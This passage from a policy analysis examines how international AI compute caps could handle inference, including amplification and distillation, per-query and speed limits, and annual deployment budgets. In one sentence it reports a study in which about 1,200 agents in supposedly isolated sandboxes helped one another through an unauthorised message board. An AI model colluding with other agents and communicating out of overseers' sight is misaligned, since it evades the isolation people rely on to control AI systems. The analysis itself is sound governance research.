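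The limit on further training helps only partly. At 10^23 FLOP, it would block anything like Grok 4's post-training, which took about a thousand times that much. But Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that training a model to benefit from more inference can take very little extra compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the compute for fine-tuning in general at less than 1% of pre-training. For gpt-oss-120b, 1% would be 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the limit. For a 10^26 FLOP model, it would be 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit, so the rule restricts changes to the largest models more than to mid-sized ones.

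The draft also sets this limit per run. A developer could ask to train an old model several times with slightly less than 10^23 FLOP each time, and inspectors would have to notice the pattern and refuse. Treaty drafters could prevent this by limiting the total compute used to train each model further.

### A lower threshold for models that reason at length

Ord suggests using two thresholds as another way to allow for inference. The higher would apply to all models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training. The lower, at perhaps 10^24, would apply only to models post-trained to use a lot of inference. He was writing about thresholds that trigger regulatory duties, but a treaty could use the same structure for a prohibition.

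The gap of two orders of magnitude leaves a margin for about 250 times the usual inference at an exchange rate of 1.2, and about 630 times at 1.4. The arrangement would restrict models that can't make good use of long reasoning less than a single cap at 10^24 would. For example, the developer of a translation program that answers at once could train it with up to 100 times more compute.

Ord warns that the lower threshold would also make the rules more complex and less clear-cut, when compute thresholds work because they are clear-cut. Inspectors can add up FLOP, but they would have to use their own judgment to decide whether some post-training was meant to enable long reasoning. The leading language models now routinely reason at length, so in practice the lower threshold would apply to most of the models that matter.

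Repeated sampling poses a more basic difficulty. In Brown and colleagues' tests, it greatly improved an ordinary model's results without any special post-training. Under the two-threshold rule, a developer could legally train a far larger ordinary model, and its users could then sample from it as often as they liked. Someone could also add the reasoning training afterwards with little extra compute. A single low cap avoids these problems because it applies to all models, though it also rules out some harmless ones.

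### Testing with a large inference budget

Regulators could also test what a model does when given plenty of inference compute, as Ord recommends, and restrict it if the results are alarming. The EU's code of practice already covers inference, and the AI Act lets regulators designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. California's SB 53 doesn't allow this, according to Ord.

A test measures capability directly, so it needs no exchange rate between training and inference compute. It also reflects better data and algorithms, which a FLOP count misses. But it gives developers less certainty, because they can't know before training whether the finished model will pass.

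MIRI would also prefer to limit capability directly, but warns that a dangerous model may already exist by the time anyone tests it. The agreement reduces this problem by letting the technical body request copies of a model at intervals during an approved run and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Testing those copies with heavy inference would give an earlier warning than using the usual amount.

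The tester's budget still has to match that of the most determined user. If a model succeeds at an attack once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing it succeed, but a user who makes 1,000 has a 63% chance. A long hacking run cost AISI about $10, so 1,000 attempts would cost about $10,000 for one task and $780,000 for a set of 78 tasks, for each model. A government could afford this for the few models near the cap, though not for every version of every model. It would also have to repeat the tests when someone wrote better software for running the models.

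Tests are most useful for checking the margin. If new models trained at the cap perform much better with heavy inference than the drafters expected, regulators learn that the cap is too high while the models are still far below the dangerous level.

### Lowering the cap as methods improve

A fixed cap becomes weaker as algorithms improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers hard-coded thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Regulators could lower the cap on a schedule, but it would soon become very small. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP has to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years to stay equally strict. The unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s that needed two years to exceed the original cap could then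 exceed the new one in a week.

Scher and colleagues expect that under such trends, inspections that aren't draconian could last only a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. If the agreement's ban on research works, the cap can stay where it is. But the ban is likely to be weakest for inference. Inspectors can check a monitored training run's code against a list of approved techniques, whereas someone with an existing model can test a new prompt or a new way to choose among its answers on a few rented chips. Any such improvement would help the exempt models as well as new ones, and a lower cap would affect only the new ones.

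A cap can also be too low to be practical. Another reader of MIRI's post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough to build superintelligence, and argued that governments should plan so that they never have to enforce a limit that low, since one H100 running at full speed could do the work in just over a day. Each time a drafter lowers the cap to allow for inference or better algorithms, it gets closer to that point and prohibits more harmless models.

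The agreement does let the head of the technical body lower the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council approves it. The council would begin with the United States and China as its only members, and it acts by consensus. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it prevents one country from weakening the limits under short-term pressure, but it also means that either country could let a stricter cap lapse by withholding its approval.

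## What if a deployed model's output is used to train another model?

Any rule that exempts inference from a training cap has to define where use ends and training begins, because developers can train new models on the text a deployed model generates. If the compute used to generate that text never counts, a developer close to the cap can do much of the work of building a better model by running the one it already has.

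### Amplification and distillation

Ord describes a cycle that would take full advantage of such an exemption. A developer first amplifies a model by having it answer many questions with far more inference than usual and keeping the best answers. The developer then trains a model to give those answers directly, without the long reasoning or repeated attempts, a step called distillation. With ordinary inference, the new model does better than the old one, and the developer can amplify it in turn.

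The proven case is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program mentioned earlier. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind describe its training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program began with a network of random parameters and no human games. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move (p) and a forecast of who will win (v). The program amplifies this snap judgment with a search that explores 1,600 continuations before each move and produces better move probabilities (π). It plays a whole game against itself this way and records the winner (z). Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

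loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong winner, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those the search produced. The third, weighted by a constant c, penalizes extreme parameter values. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which makes them stronger.

A second, larger version played 29 million games over 40 days. Ord works out that this was about 1,160 rounds, at 25,000 games each. The table gives the final ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

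| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, the network played almost as well as AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics chips. Distillation had moved a lot of skill from the search into the parameters, though search still added 2,130 points. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), an earlier version of his report, Ord explains that progress stopped once the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the results of its own search.

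Nearly all the compute in this process was inference. In a shorter, three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games. If a game lasted 200 moves, the searches ran the network about 1.6 trillion times. Training used 1.4 billion positions (700,000 batches of 2,048), and each took about three times as much compute as running the network once. The searches therefore used roughly 360 times as much compute as the training. A cap that counted only parameter updates would have covered about 0.3% of the total.

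### How far does this work for language models?

A single round of training one model on another's output works. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points to small models that learned to reason at length and performed impressively after DeepSeek trained them on the outputs of its larger R1 model.

A model can also learn from its own answers. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, questions in mathematics, science and coding without any solutions. In the most thorough version, the model wrote eight answers to each question and then checked every answer in three ways, five times each. An answer went into the training data only if it passed all 15 checks. After training on these answers, the model scored 10 points higher on one mathematics competition and 6.7 points higher on another, with a single attempt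 per problem. In most settings, it also beat the original model when the original used the same kind of checks at test time.

Each question could take up to 128 runs of the model, or up to 6.8 million runs for the 53,125 mathematics questions. The filtering was essential, at least for code, where training on unfiltered answers made the model worse. The gains were smaller and less consistent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

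Nobody has publicly shown a language model improving over hundreds of rounds as AlphaGo Zero did. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory appeared to have made the full cycle work for language models, which he took as a reason for doubt. The gains might stop after a few rounds, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. Go's rules also settle who won, while most questions people ask a language model have no such test. He thinks the cycle might work for mathematics and coding but not more widely.

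A theoretical result from *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) suggests another limit. Its method trains a model to produce on its first attempt the answer it would otherwise reach by repeated refinement. In an idealised version, the model's first attempt after n rounds of training is as good as the original model's attempt number n + 1, so nine rounds would bring it level with the original's tenth attempt. This saves a lot of inference, but the model never gets beyond what the original could have reached with enough refinement. To improve further, as AlphaGo Zero did, the trained model has to make the next round of amplification produce better results as well as take fewer steps.

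### Counting by activity or by destination

A lawmaker could draw the line between use and training in two ways. Under an activity rule, compute counts if it updates a model's parameters, and all running of a model is exempt. Under a destination rule, if a developer trains a model on an answer, the inference that produced the answer counts toward that model's training compute.

The activity rule is simpler, and inspectors would need to know only what the chips did, not how the results were used. But it would exempt all the self-play behind AlphaGo Zero and even the attempts a language model generates during reinforcement learning.

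European rules lean toward counting inference compute according to how its output is used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should apply the AI Act. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer's estimate of training compute must include the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has written. The rescinded Biden order left this out, as Epoch AI notes in an analysis written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. The European duties begin only when a company puts a model on the EU market, and Ord warns that a company could go through many rounds of training models on earlier models' output before any outsider learned of it. To cover those internal rounds, a cap would have to apply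 before each training run.

Purpose-made training data is the easy case for a destination rule. Ordinary customer answers are harder. Suppose the example model with 100 billion active parameters gives customers 100 million answers in March, each 10,000 tokens long. That takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, all of it deployment compute, and the company stores the answers. In April it runs an automatic checker over them, picks the best million and trains the same model further on those. The table compares three ways of counting with MIRI's limits for further training of an existing model, leaving out the compute for the checker:

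| What counts | Total | Under MIRI's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the chosen answers | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | Free |
| The above, plus generating the chosen answers | 8 × 10^21 FLOP | Free |
| The above, plus generating all the answers the checker considered | about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Illegal |

The activity rule gives the first total. A destination rule could give either of the others, depending on how it treats the rejected answers. One good reason to count them is that a right answer that turns up once in 100 attempts takes 100 attempts to find. But 99% of the compute in March went to answers that the company never trained on, and customers would have asked for them anyway.

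A reasonable compromise is to count every attempt at a question if the developer trains on the answer. If the model made one attempt per customer, the total stays at 8 × 10^21 FLOP. If the service made 100 attempts per customer and returned the best, generating the million answers took 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the training would be illegal. This rule would cover deliberate amplification even when a paying customer received the result.

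The charge is retrospective, because in March nobody knew which answers would become training data. This is less unfair because the company picks the data before the run starts, so it can add up the charge and leave some answers out. Ord's main objection to including deployment compute in a threshold, in the Forethought version, is that the threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A destination rule largely avoids this problem, since the charge belongs to the new model and is settled before anyone uses that model. If the same answers go into two models, each should carry the full charge, because a per-model cap limits the compute used to make each model.

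### Records, purchases and the public web

To apply a destination rule, a developer would need to record, for every answer it might later train on, which model wrote it, how many tokens the model processed, and how many other attempts the model made. Multiplying the number of tokens by twice the number of active parameters gives the FLOP. Larsen and Dean's disclosure form is a rough version of this, recording how much of the compute a company used to serve customers produced outputs it later trained on.

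Some in the industry say that even this is impractical. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the EU to drop the tracking of compute for synthetic data. It argues that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset, and that isolating the compute for the part they use is "technically infeasible". For data made specifically for training, a regulator could count all the compute used to make it, even if the developer trains on only part of the data. The objection is stronger for mixed collections of old text, because the records may never have existed.

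*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including for making data, training any teacher model and exploring versions it later abandons. This is stricter than Aguirre's method, which leaves out versions that people reject. The proposal would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, provided the work doesn't also make the model more capable. The developer would have to justify its estimates and exemptions in an itemised report that auditors could check.

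Outputs bought from another company would count too. The buyer usually can't know how many FLOP the seller used, so Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate. They also recommend a separate spending threshold, partly because auditors can check a bill even when nobody will disclose the compute it paid for. The estimate could still be far off. A buyer who thinks the seller's model has 50 billion active parameters when it has 500 billion would report a tenth of the true figure.

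They would not count the compute behind publicly available material, because nobody can reliably trace the origins of public text and models and everyone already has access to them. Without an exception, though, a developer could publish half-finished work and then download it without its compute being counted. They therefore suggest that regulators keep counting a developer's own recent releases, for instance those from the six months before a project begins. They also treat formal partners as a single developer. A company could still avoid the six-month rule by waiting seven months, and two companies with no formal agreement could publish data for each other. A treaty would be safer if it counted a developer's own releases whatever their age.

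Another question is whether to count the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI identifies three sources of compute in distillation, which are training the student, training the teacher and producing the outputs the student learns from. Most policies count only the first. DistilBERT, an early language model made this way, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The EU guidelines count the original model's compute when a company distils a smaller version from it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

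If a cap counted a teacher model's training compute toward any student trained on its outputs, every student of an exempt 10^26 FLOP model would exceed a 10^24 FLOP limit before its own training began. The drafters might want this, because otherwise developers could pass the abilities of old frontier models to new ones that are much cheaper to run. But text from those older models is now spread across the web, so a strict rule would make most recent web text unusable. A more workable rule would count the teacher's training compute only when a developer deliberately collects its outputs, and would exempt text found by chance. Inspectors would then have to judge intent, and they would miss some cases.

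### Is training data already getting cheap to generate?

The size of the loophole depends on how much inference compute developers use to generate training data. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a Microsoft model known for its heavy use of such data, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, and calls this a relatively extreme example. A destination rule would have raised phi-4's total by about a quarter, whereas it would have raised AlphaGo Zero's by a factor of several hundred. But no developer has yet had to work under a training cap that excluded inference.

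Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that developers are preparing to generate much more data. He compared models' sizes with those the Chinchilla rule recommends for their training compute, and found that the ratio of actual to recommended size fell by 42% a year. Smaller models need less compute for each token, which suits a company that wants to generate a lot of text. Such text is also getting cheaper to generate. His median estimate, which is very uncertain, is that the cost of running benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year.

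He calls this evidence circumstantial, and says that the cycle of amplification and distillation is "not directly observable" in his data. Companies also want small models for other reasons, mainly because they cost less to serve to customers, and Roberts and colleagues showed that planning for repeated sampling favours small models too. Part of the shrinkage may come from the spread of models that use only some of their parameters for each token, since he counts only the active ones. He also cites research suggesting that a model below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks, however much data it trains on, which would limit how far distillation can shrink a model.

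Some of the 73-fold fall in price comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, not from fewer operations. An activity rule would let developers spend the whole saving on more training data. Under a destination rule, they could generate more data only to the extent that each answer takes fewer FLOP.

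## Would a limit on each query or each running system work?

If a training cap counts inference only when its output becomes training data, all other uses of a model remain unlimited. A government could limit them directly by capping how much compute a model may use at a time. A per-query limit would cap the FLOP or tokens used to produce one reply. A session limit would cover everything a model does between receiving a job and finishing it, including tool use and the work of any helper copies. A rate limit would cap the FLOP/s at which one AI system runs, however long it runs.

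The per-query limit responds to Ord's worry about someone who uses a lot of compute on a few dangerous tasks. If a law allowed 100 times the compute of an ordinary 1,000-token reply, the example model could use 100,000 tokens, or 2 × 10^16 FLOP. At an exchange rate of 1.2, the reply could still be as good as one from a model with 46 times the training compute. Lawmakers would also have to choose whether to set the limit in tokens or in FLOP. Tokens are easy to count, but limiting them would let large models use far more computation than small ones. A limit in FLOP would give developers another reason to train small models on more text.

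Session limits address long autonomous work, where an agent acts for hours or days before anyone looks at the result. Judging by AISI's hacking tests, cutting an agent's budget from 50 million tokens to 2.5 million would shorten the tasks it can handle from about 14 hours of human work to 2. A milder rule would require a person to review the agent's work every few million tokens before it could continue, though this wouldn't reduce total compute. Both rules need accurate metering, which even careful testers can get wrong, as Epoch AI did with its spending limit on the Erdős conjectures.

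The case for a rate limit is that a model can stay within a token budget and still finish before anyone has time to react. Aguirre warns that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people, and he wants caps on running AI partly to stop it from "operating too quickly".

### Aguirre's speed limit

Keep the Future Human proposes a hard limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on how fast a system can run, alongside its cap on the total compute behind each output. Companies would have to report models that run faster than 10^18 FLOP/s. The essay also proposes strict liability for the most dangerous systems, under which developers would pay for harm even if nobody proved them at fault. According to its appendixes, a developer could avoid strict liability by keeping both training compute and running speed to no more than a tenth of the caps.

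Few other proposals contain anything similar. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found only two that prohibit processing speeds above a fixed figure. The other is *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It would require a licence from 10^17 FLOP/s and prohibit anything above 10^19. Koopmanschap and Barten list this as a general limit on processing speed, with no separate figure for inference, and their comparison includes no limits on a single query or session. Other authors use FLOP/s mainly to judge what hardware could train. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, treats it as a sign of a cluster's capacity for large training runs.

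The table converts the four figures, using an H100's nominal speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s:

| Speed | Rule | H100s | Tokens per second from the example model | Time to perform 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Licence (Miotti and colleagues) | 100 | 500,000 | 317 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Reporting (Aguirre) | 1,000 | 5 million | 32 years |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | Prohibition (Miotti and colleagues) | 10,000 | 50 million | 3.2 years |
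| 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibition (Aguirre) | 100,000 | 500 million | 116 days |

In four months, a system running at Aguirre's limit would perform as many operations as the largest training run he would allow. It would draw roughly 100 megawatts, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s.

These conversions depend on how the law counts operations. An H100 sustains only about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so a limit on the operations actually performed would allow 250,000 chips instead of 100,000. Chips also perform more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, suggested counting 16-bit operations for this reason. His later essay probably mixes precisions when it equates 1,000 H100s with 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, since a B200 performs only a little over twice as many 16-bit operations per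 second as an H100.

### What would 10^20 FLOP/s restrain?

In the 2023 essay, Aguirre estimates that a language model needs to produce about 7 tokens a second to keep up with human thought. By that measure, the example model running at his limit would match the output of 71 million people. A much larger model, trained with 10^27 FLOP, would have about 2.9 trillion parameters under the Chinchilla rule, and at the limit it could still match the output of about 2.5 million people.

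Aguirre puts human speed for a model like GPT-4 at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, so his limit is at least 10,000 times higher. The gap may be much bigger, because his lower figure comes from a leaked claim that GPT-4 used 560 trillion FLOP per token. At two FLOP per active parameter, that would mean 280 trillion active parameters, so the correct figure is probably 560 billion FLOP. Human speed would then take only about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a small fraction of one chip's capacity.

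The limit also does little to keep an AI system slow enough for people to supervise. FLOP/s measures a system's total computation each second, whether it runs one very fast chain of reasoning or many slow ones. If the 2.9-trillion-parameter model reasoned 300 times as fast as a person, one chain would use 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and about 8,000 such chains would fit under the limit. If a government wanted people to be able to follow what a system was doing, it would do better to limit tokens per second in each chain or require a pause before certain actions.

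The limit also would not hinder someone with one dangerous task. A hacking attempt with AISI's largest budget of 50 million tokens would use 10^19 FLOP on the example model. At Aguirre's limit, the model could perform the operations for 1,000 such attempts in 100 seconds. Lowering the limit would not help much, because the user could wait longer. To make a single attempt last a week, the government would have to limit the model to 83 tokens a second, which is less than 2% of one H100's nominal speed.

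The limit would restrain a single project that runs more than 100,000 H100s together. This fits Aguirre's main purpose, which is to prevent a runaway in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. But his *Keep the Future Human* calls a compute or inference limit a "somewhat blunt tool" and says that, unless the limit is quite low, it probably won't prevent artificial general intelligence powerful enough to disrupt society.

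Even against a runaway, a limit on each system doesn't restrict how many systems can run. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If the average chip were as fast as an H100, those chips could run about 200 systems at once, each at the limit.

### Where does one query or system end?

Agent software already breaks one job into many queries. When an agent runs a program or opens a web page, the software typically sends the result back to the model as a new query. A limit on each query would barely affect such an agent, even if the whole job took 50 million tokens. To limit the whole job, somebody has to decide which queries belong to it.

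Users can also divide the work on purpose. Many short attempts can beat one long attempt if somebody can pick out the successful one, so a per-query limit would be weakest for tasks such as hacking, where success is easy to check. Tasks that need one long effort are harder to divide, but a user can ask the model to summarize its progress and paste the summary into a new session. Summaries lose some detail, so session limits would still reduce performance on long jobs, though by less than the figures for a fixed token budget suggest.

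If a regulator limited each account's total use, a firm with 10,000 employees on one account might reach the limit through ordinary office work, while one person with 50 accounts could keep each of them below it. Identity checks would make it harder to open extra accounts at any one provider, but a regulator still wouldn't know from them that the same person also uses two other providers and a model on rented chips.

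Defining a running system is no easier. If a system means a model, all the users of a popular model share one allowance. If it means a data centre, copies working together from two data centres get two allowances. It seems more sensible to count copies that communicate with each other as one system, but developers may not know which copies do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated in separate sandboxes, had helped one another through an unauthorised message board.

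### Does tracing cause and effect solve the problem?

Aguirre defines a system's speed without referring to accounts or data centres. He starts from his total for each output, which counts every computation that could have changed the result. The appendixes define the Inference Compute Rate as the change in this total from one output to the next, per second. They explain this as the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time between the two outputs.

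A limit that counts all the computation contributing to a result handles deliberate splitting well. If agents at five companies automatically pass their results to one another, their computation is counted together, whichever account paid for it. Two customers who happen to use the same model at the same time are still counted separately.

Because the count stops where people make significant changes, a developer could run ten clusters at just under 10^20 FLOP/s each, have staff rewrite the messages that pass between them, and claim ten separate allowances. This may be acceptable, since the clusters could then cooperate only as fast as people could read and edit the messages, which is roughly the effect a speed limit is meant to have.

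Text on the open web poses a harder problem. Because doubtful connections count, an agent that reads a page written by another company's model and not edited by a human would add that model's computation to its own total. As AI writes more of the web, a strict reading would merge many unrelated services into one system. Lawmakers would need an exception for slight or accidental influence, and developers would argue about what it covered.

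The rate of compute use is also ambiguous when a cluster works on several problems in parallel. Suppose it works on two at once for an hour, spending 10^17 FLOP/s on each, and finishes them one second apart. Each answer took 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. If the rate is the difference between the compute used for the two answers, divided by the time between them, it is zero. If it is the compute used for the second answer divided by that time, it is 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, well over the limit, even though the cluster never ran faster than 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A law could fix this by averaging over a set period, such as an hour, but a developer could then exceed the limit in short bursts.

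For everyday purposes, Aguirre suggests treating the speed of a network running at a steady rate as roughly the total speed of the cluster running it. Inspectors could measure this much more easily, but it changes what the limit covers. Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month come to about 1.2 billion a second. With an average of 5 billion active parameters, that traffic would take 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, well below the limit. If the average model were as large as the example model, the traffic would take 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, well above the limit. Google could comply by spreading the work over several clusters, and its users would notice no difference. A developer could do the same with thousands of cooperating agents, so the approximation brings back the problem that the full definition solves.

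Aguirre's example of how to enforce the caps has a related gap. It requires closer verification for clusters that can reach 10^18 FLOP/s and have high-speed connections between their chips. Training a large model currently needs such connections, but agents that exchange written messages can use an ordinary internet link. A hundred clusters just under 10^18 FLOP/s could therefore work together at almost 10^20 FLOP/s without triggering closer verification. Hardware that meters inference or restricts which chips may connect could help enforce a limit on each cluster, but someone would still have to decide which clusters to count together.

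### The limits that providers already set

AI companies already limit how fast their customers can use a model, so the basic tools for such a limit exist. Ansari examined the published rules of four large providers in May 2026. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens (the tokens the model reads) a minute. Its highest published tier allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens a minute. OpenAI sets separate limits on requests and tokens, both per minute and per day. All four providers also record how many tokens each request uses.

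Companies set these limits to manage billing, prevent abuse and share scarce capacity. OpenAI customers move up through its paid tiers as their total payments pass thresholds from $5 to $1,000, so those who spend the most get the highest limits. A legal ceiling would instead have to restrict someone willing to spend heavily on one task. Even Anthropic's lowest tier would let a model read 43 million tokens in a day, not far below AISI's largest token budget for a hacking exercise. Processing the highest tier's 10 million tokens a minute would take the example model 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about one three-thousandth of Aguirre's limit.

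Effort settings serve yet another purpose, which is to let customers save time or money. Google lets users of its Gemini 3 models choose among four levels of thinking, from minimal to high. A customer who picks a lower level for one request can pick a higher one for the next.

Ansari thinks rate limits could become a tool of regulation, because a government could change how much inference customers can buy without new infrastructure. A legal per-query limit would probably be just as easy for a willing company to apply, but it would be harder to enforce against unwilling actors. Ansari assessed rate limits against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of ability with four roles, such as user or host. He found the limits adequate against two, partly effective against four, and not applicable to the other six. None of the twenty mechanisms in his survey was adequate against a state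 that runs its own models.

Customer limits also don't cover the developer's own staff, who can usually run a model without paying for it by the token. A legal ceiling would have to cover them, since long autonomous work on AI research is likely to happen inside the developer first. People who download a published model and run it on their own chips can remove any limit in the software.

A softer alternative is to treat heavy inference as a warning sign. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests making cloud companies track when the inference compute spent on a model passes some threshold above its training compute. This would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because cloud companies would have to learn something about what their customers were doing. The threshold would also be very high. For the example model, it would be more than 5 trillion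 tokens, enough for 100,000 hacking attempts with AISI's largest budget.

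## Could developers and states be given total budgets for deployment compute?

An aggregate budget would limit the total deployment compute a developer or state uses over a period, such as a year. It would restrict how many copies of a model can work at the same time, and how much AI labour can go into AI research, military work or the wider economy. A ceiling on each query or system still lets a developer run as many queries or systems at once as its chips allow.

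The chips used to train a frontier model can later run many copies of it. Ord cites Amodei's estimate that they could run millions. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only one hundredth as many copies. Ord adds that the developer could instead run all the copies 100 times more slowly. Amodei put the speed of AI systems at 10 to 100 times that of people, so the slowed copies might be slower than people. Either way, the chips do one hundredth as much work in a day.

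A compute budget would limit the number of tasks to the budget divided by the compute per task. With 10^27 FLOP a year, the developer of the example model with 100 billion active parameters could provide 5 trillion ordinary replies of 1,000 tokens, or 50 billion replies with 100 times the inference compute. Heavy inference for some users would leave less compute for the rest. But the budget would do almost nothing to prevent a single dangerous task, because a hacking attempt with AISI's largest token budget would use one hundred-millionth of the developer's annual compute.

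### Working out the total

A regulator could estimate a developer's deployment compute from its hardware:

deployment compute = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's nominal speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose a developer runs its models on a million H100s for a year. Each chip has a nominal speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a year has 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. At 40% utilisation, the total is

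10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP

This is about 13,000 times the training compute of the example model and enough for it to process 63 quadrillion tokens. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026. Running all year at the same utilisation, they would perform 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, though developers use much of that for training and research.

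Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. A figure of 40% is reasonable for training, but chips that serve long conversations often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At 10% utilisation, the million H100s would perform only 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP. A regulator who assumed 40% would count four times as much compute against the developer's budget as the developer had used.

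### FLOP, tokens or chips?

Memory also makes the number of tokens a poor guide to how intensively the chips are computing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that a model reads a request by processing all its tokens in parallel, so its speed is limited by how fast the chips can do the arithmetic. For each token of the reply, though, the chips must fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

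Epoch AI calculated that 3.4 million of Nvidia's recent chips, all running the open model Kimi K2.6, could write about 20 billion tokens a second if requests were 8,000 tokens long and replies were 1,000. With requests of 128,000 tokens, they could write 500 million. A budget in output tokens would therefore allow a developer handling the longer requests 40 times as much chip time as one handling the shorter requests. Counting the tokens the model reads as well would narrow the gap to about threefold.

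But a token budget would penalise agents, which keep rereading their own history. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from cached prompts. The system has already processed this text and stored the result, so reusing it takes far less compute than processing it again. A token budget would also count a token from a tiny model the same as one from a huge model.

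Chip-hours are easier to work with, because a regulator needs to know only how many chips ran and for how long. Installed capacity is simpler still, and limiting it would also cover undeclared use, since a developer can't use chips it doesn't have. But such a limit would count idle chips and apply to training as much as to inference, so it would in effect be a limit on AI hardware.

It would be best to set the budget in FLOP, since the training cap already uses that unit, and to measure usage in chip-hours. A treaty could specify an assumed utilisation rate for converting chip-hours into FLOP, and let a developer claim a lower rate if it had records to support it.

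### Why a fixed budget loosens

Any fixed budget allows more AI work each year, and how much more depends on the unit used. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI) compares two measures of the world's AI chips: their nominal speed in 8-bit arithmetic and their capacity to run agents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the same research, gives the details. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, nominal speed grew 2.6-fold and agent capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1). The capacity measure estimates how many agents a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored history and adds about 1,000 new tokens per request.

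Each unit of nominal speed supported about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6). A fixed budget based on nominal speed would therefore have allowed about 1.8 times as many agents, even if every developer had kept the same model. A budget based on the operations chips actually perform would have avoided this, because a given model needs about the same number of operations per token on any chip.

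| Budget fixed in | What loosens it | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP actually performed | Models and software that need fewer operations per task | Varies by task |
| Nominal FLOP/s × time | Better models and software, and chips that waste less of their speed | About 1.8× in one year from chips alone |
| Chip-hours | Better models and software, and more capable chips | 8× from one H200 to one GB300 |
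| Energy | Better models and software, and chips that need less power per agent | Up to 20× from the H200 to the GB300 |

Nvidia, which sells both chips, measured the energy figure with a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Epoch AI calculated the figure of eight, and when it checked its calculations against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, estimating that the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, will raise agent capacity per chip about 2.2-fold.

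Even a budget set in operations performed would allow more work as models improved. If the FLOP needed to do a task to a given quality fell threefold each year, the same budget would allow 27 times as much work after three years. To hold the amount of AI labour steady, a government would have to cut the budget to 1/27 of its original size over those three years, and the states involved would have to agree to each cut.

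### How many agents would a budget allow?

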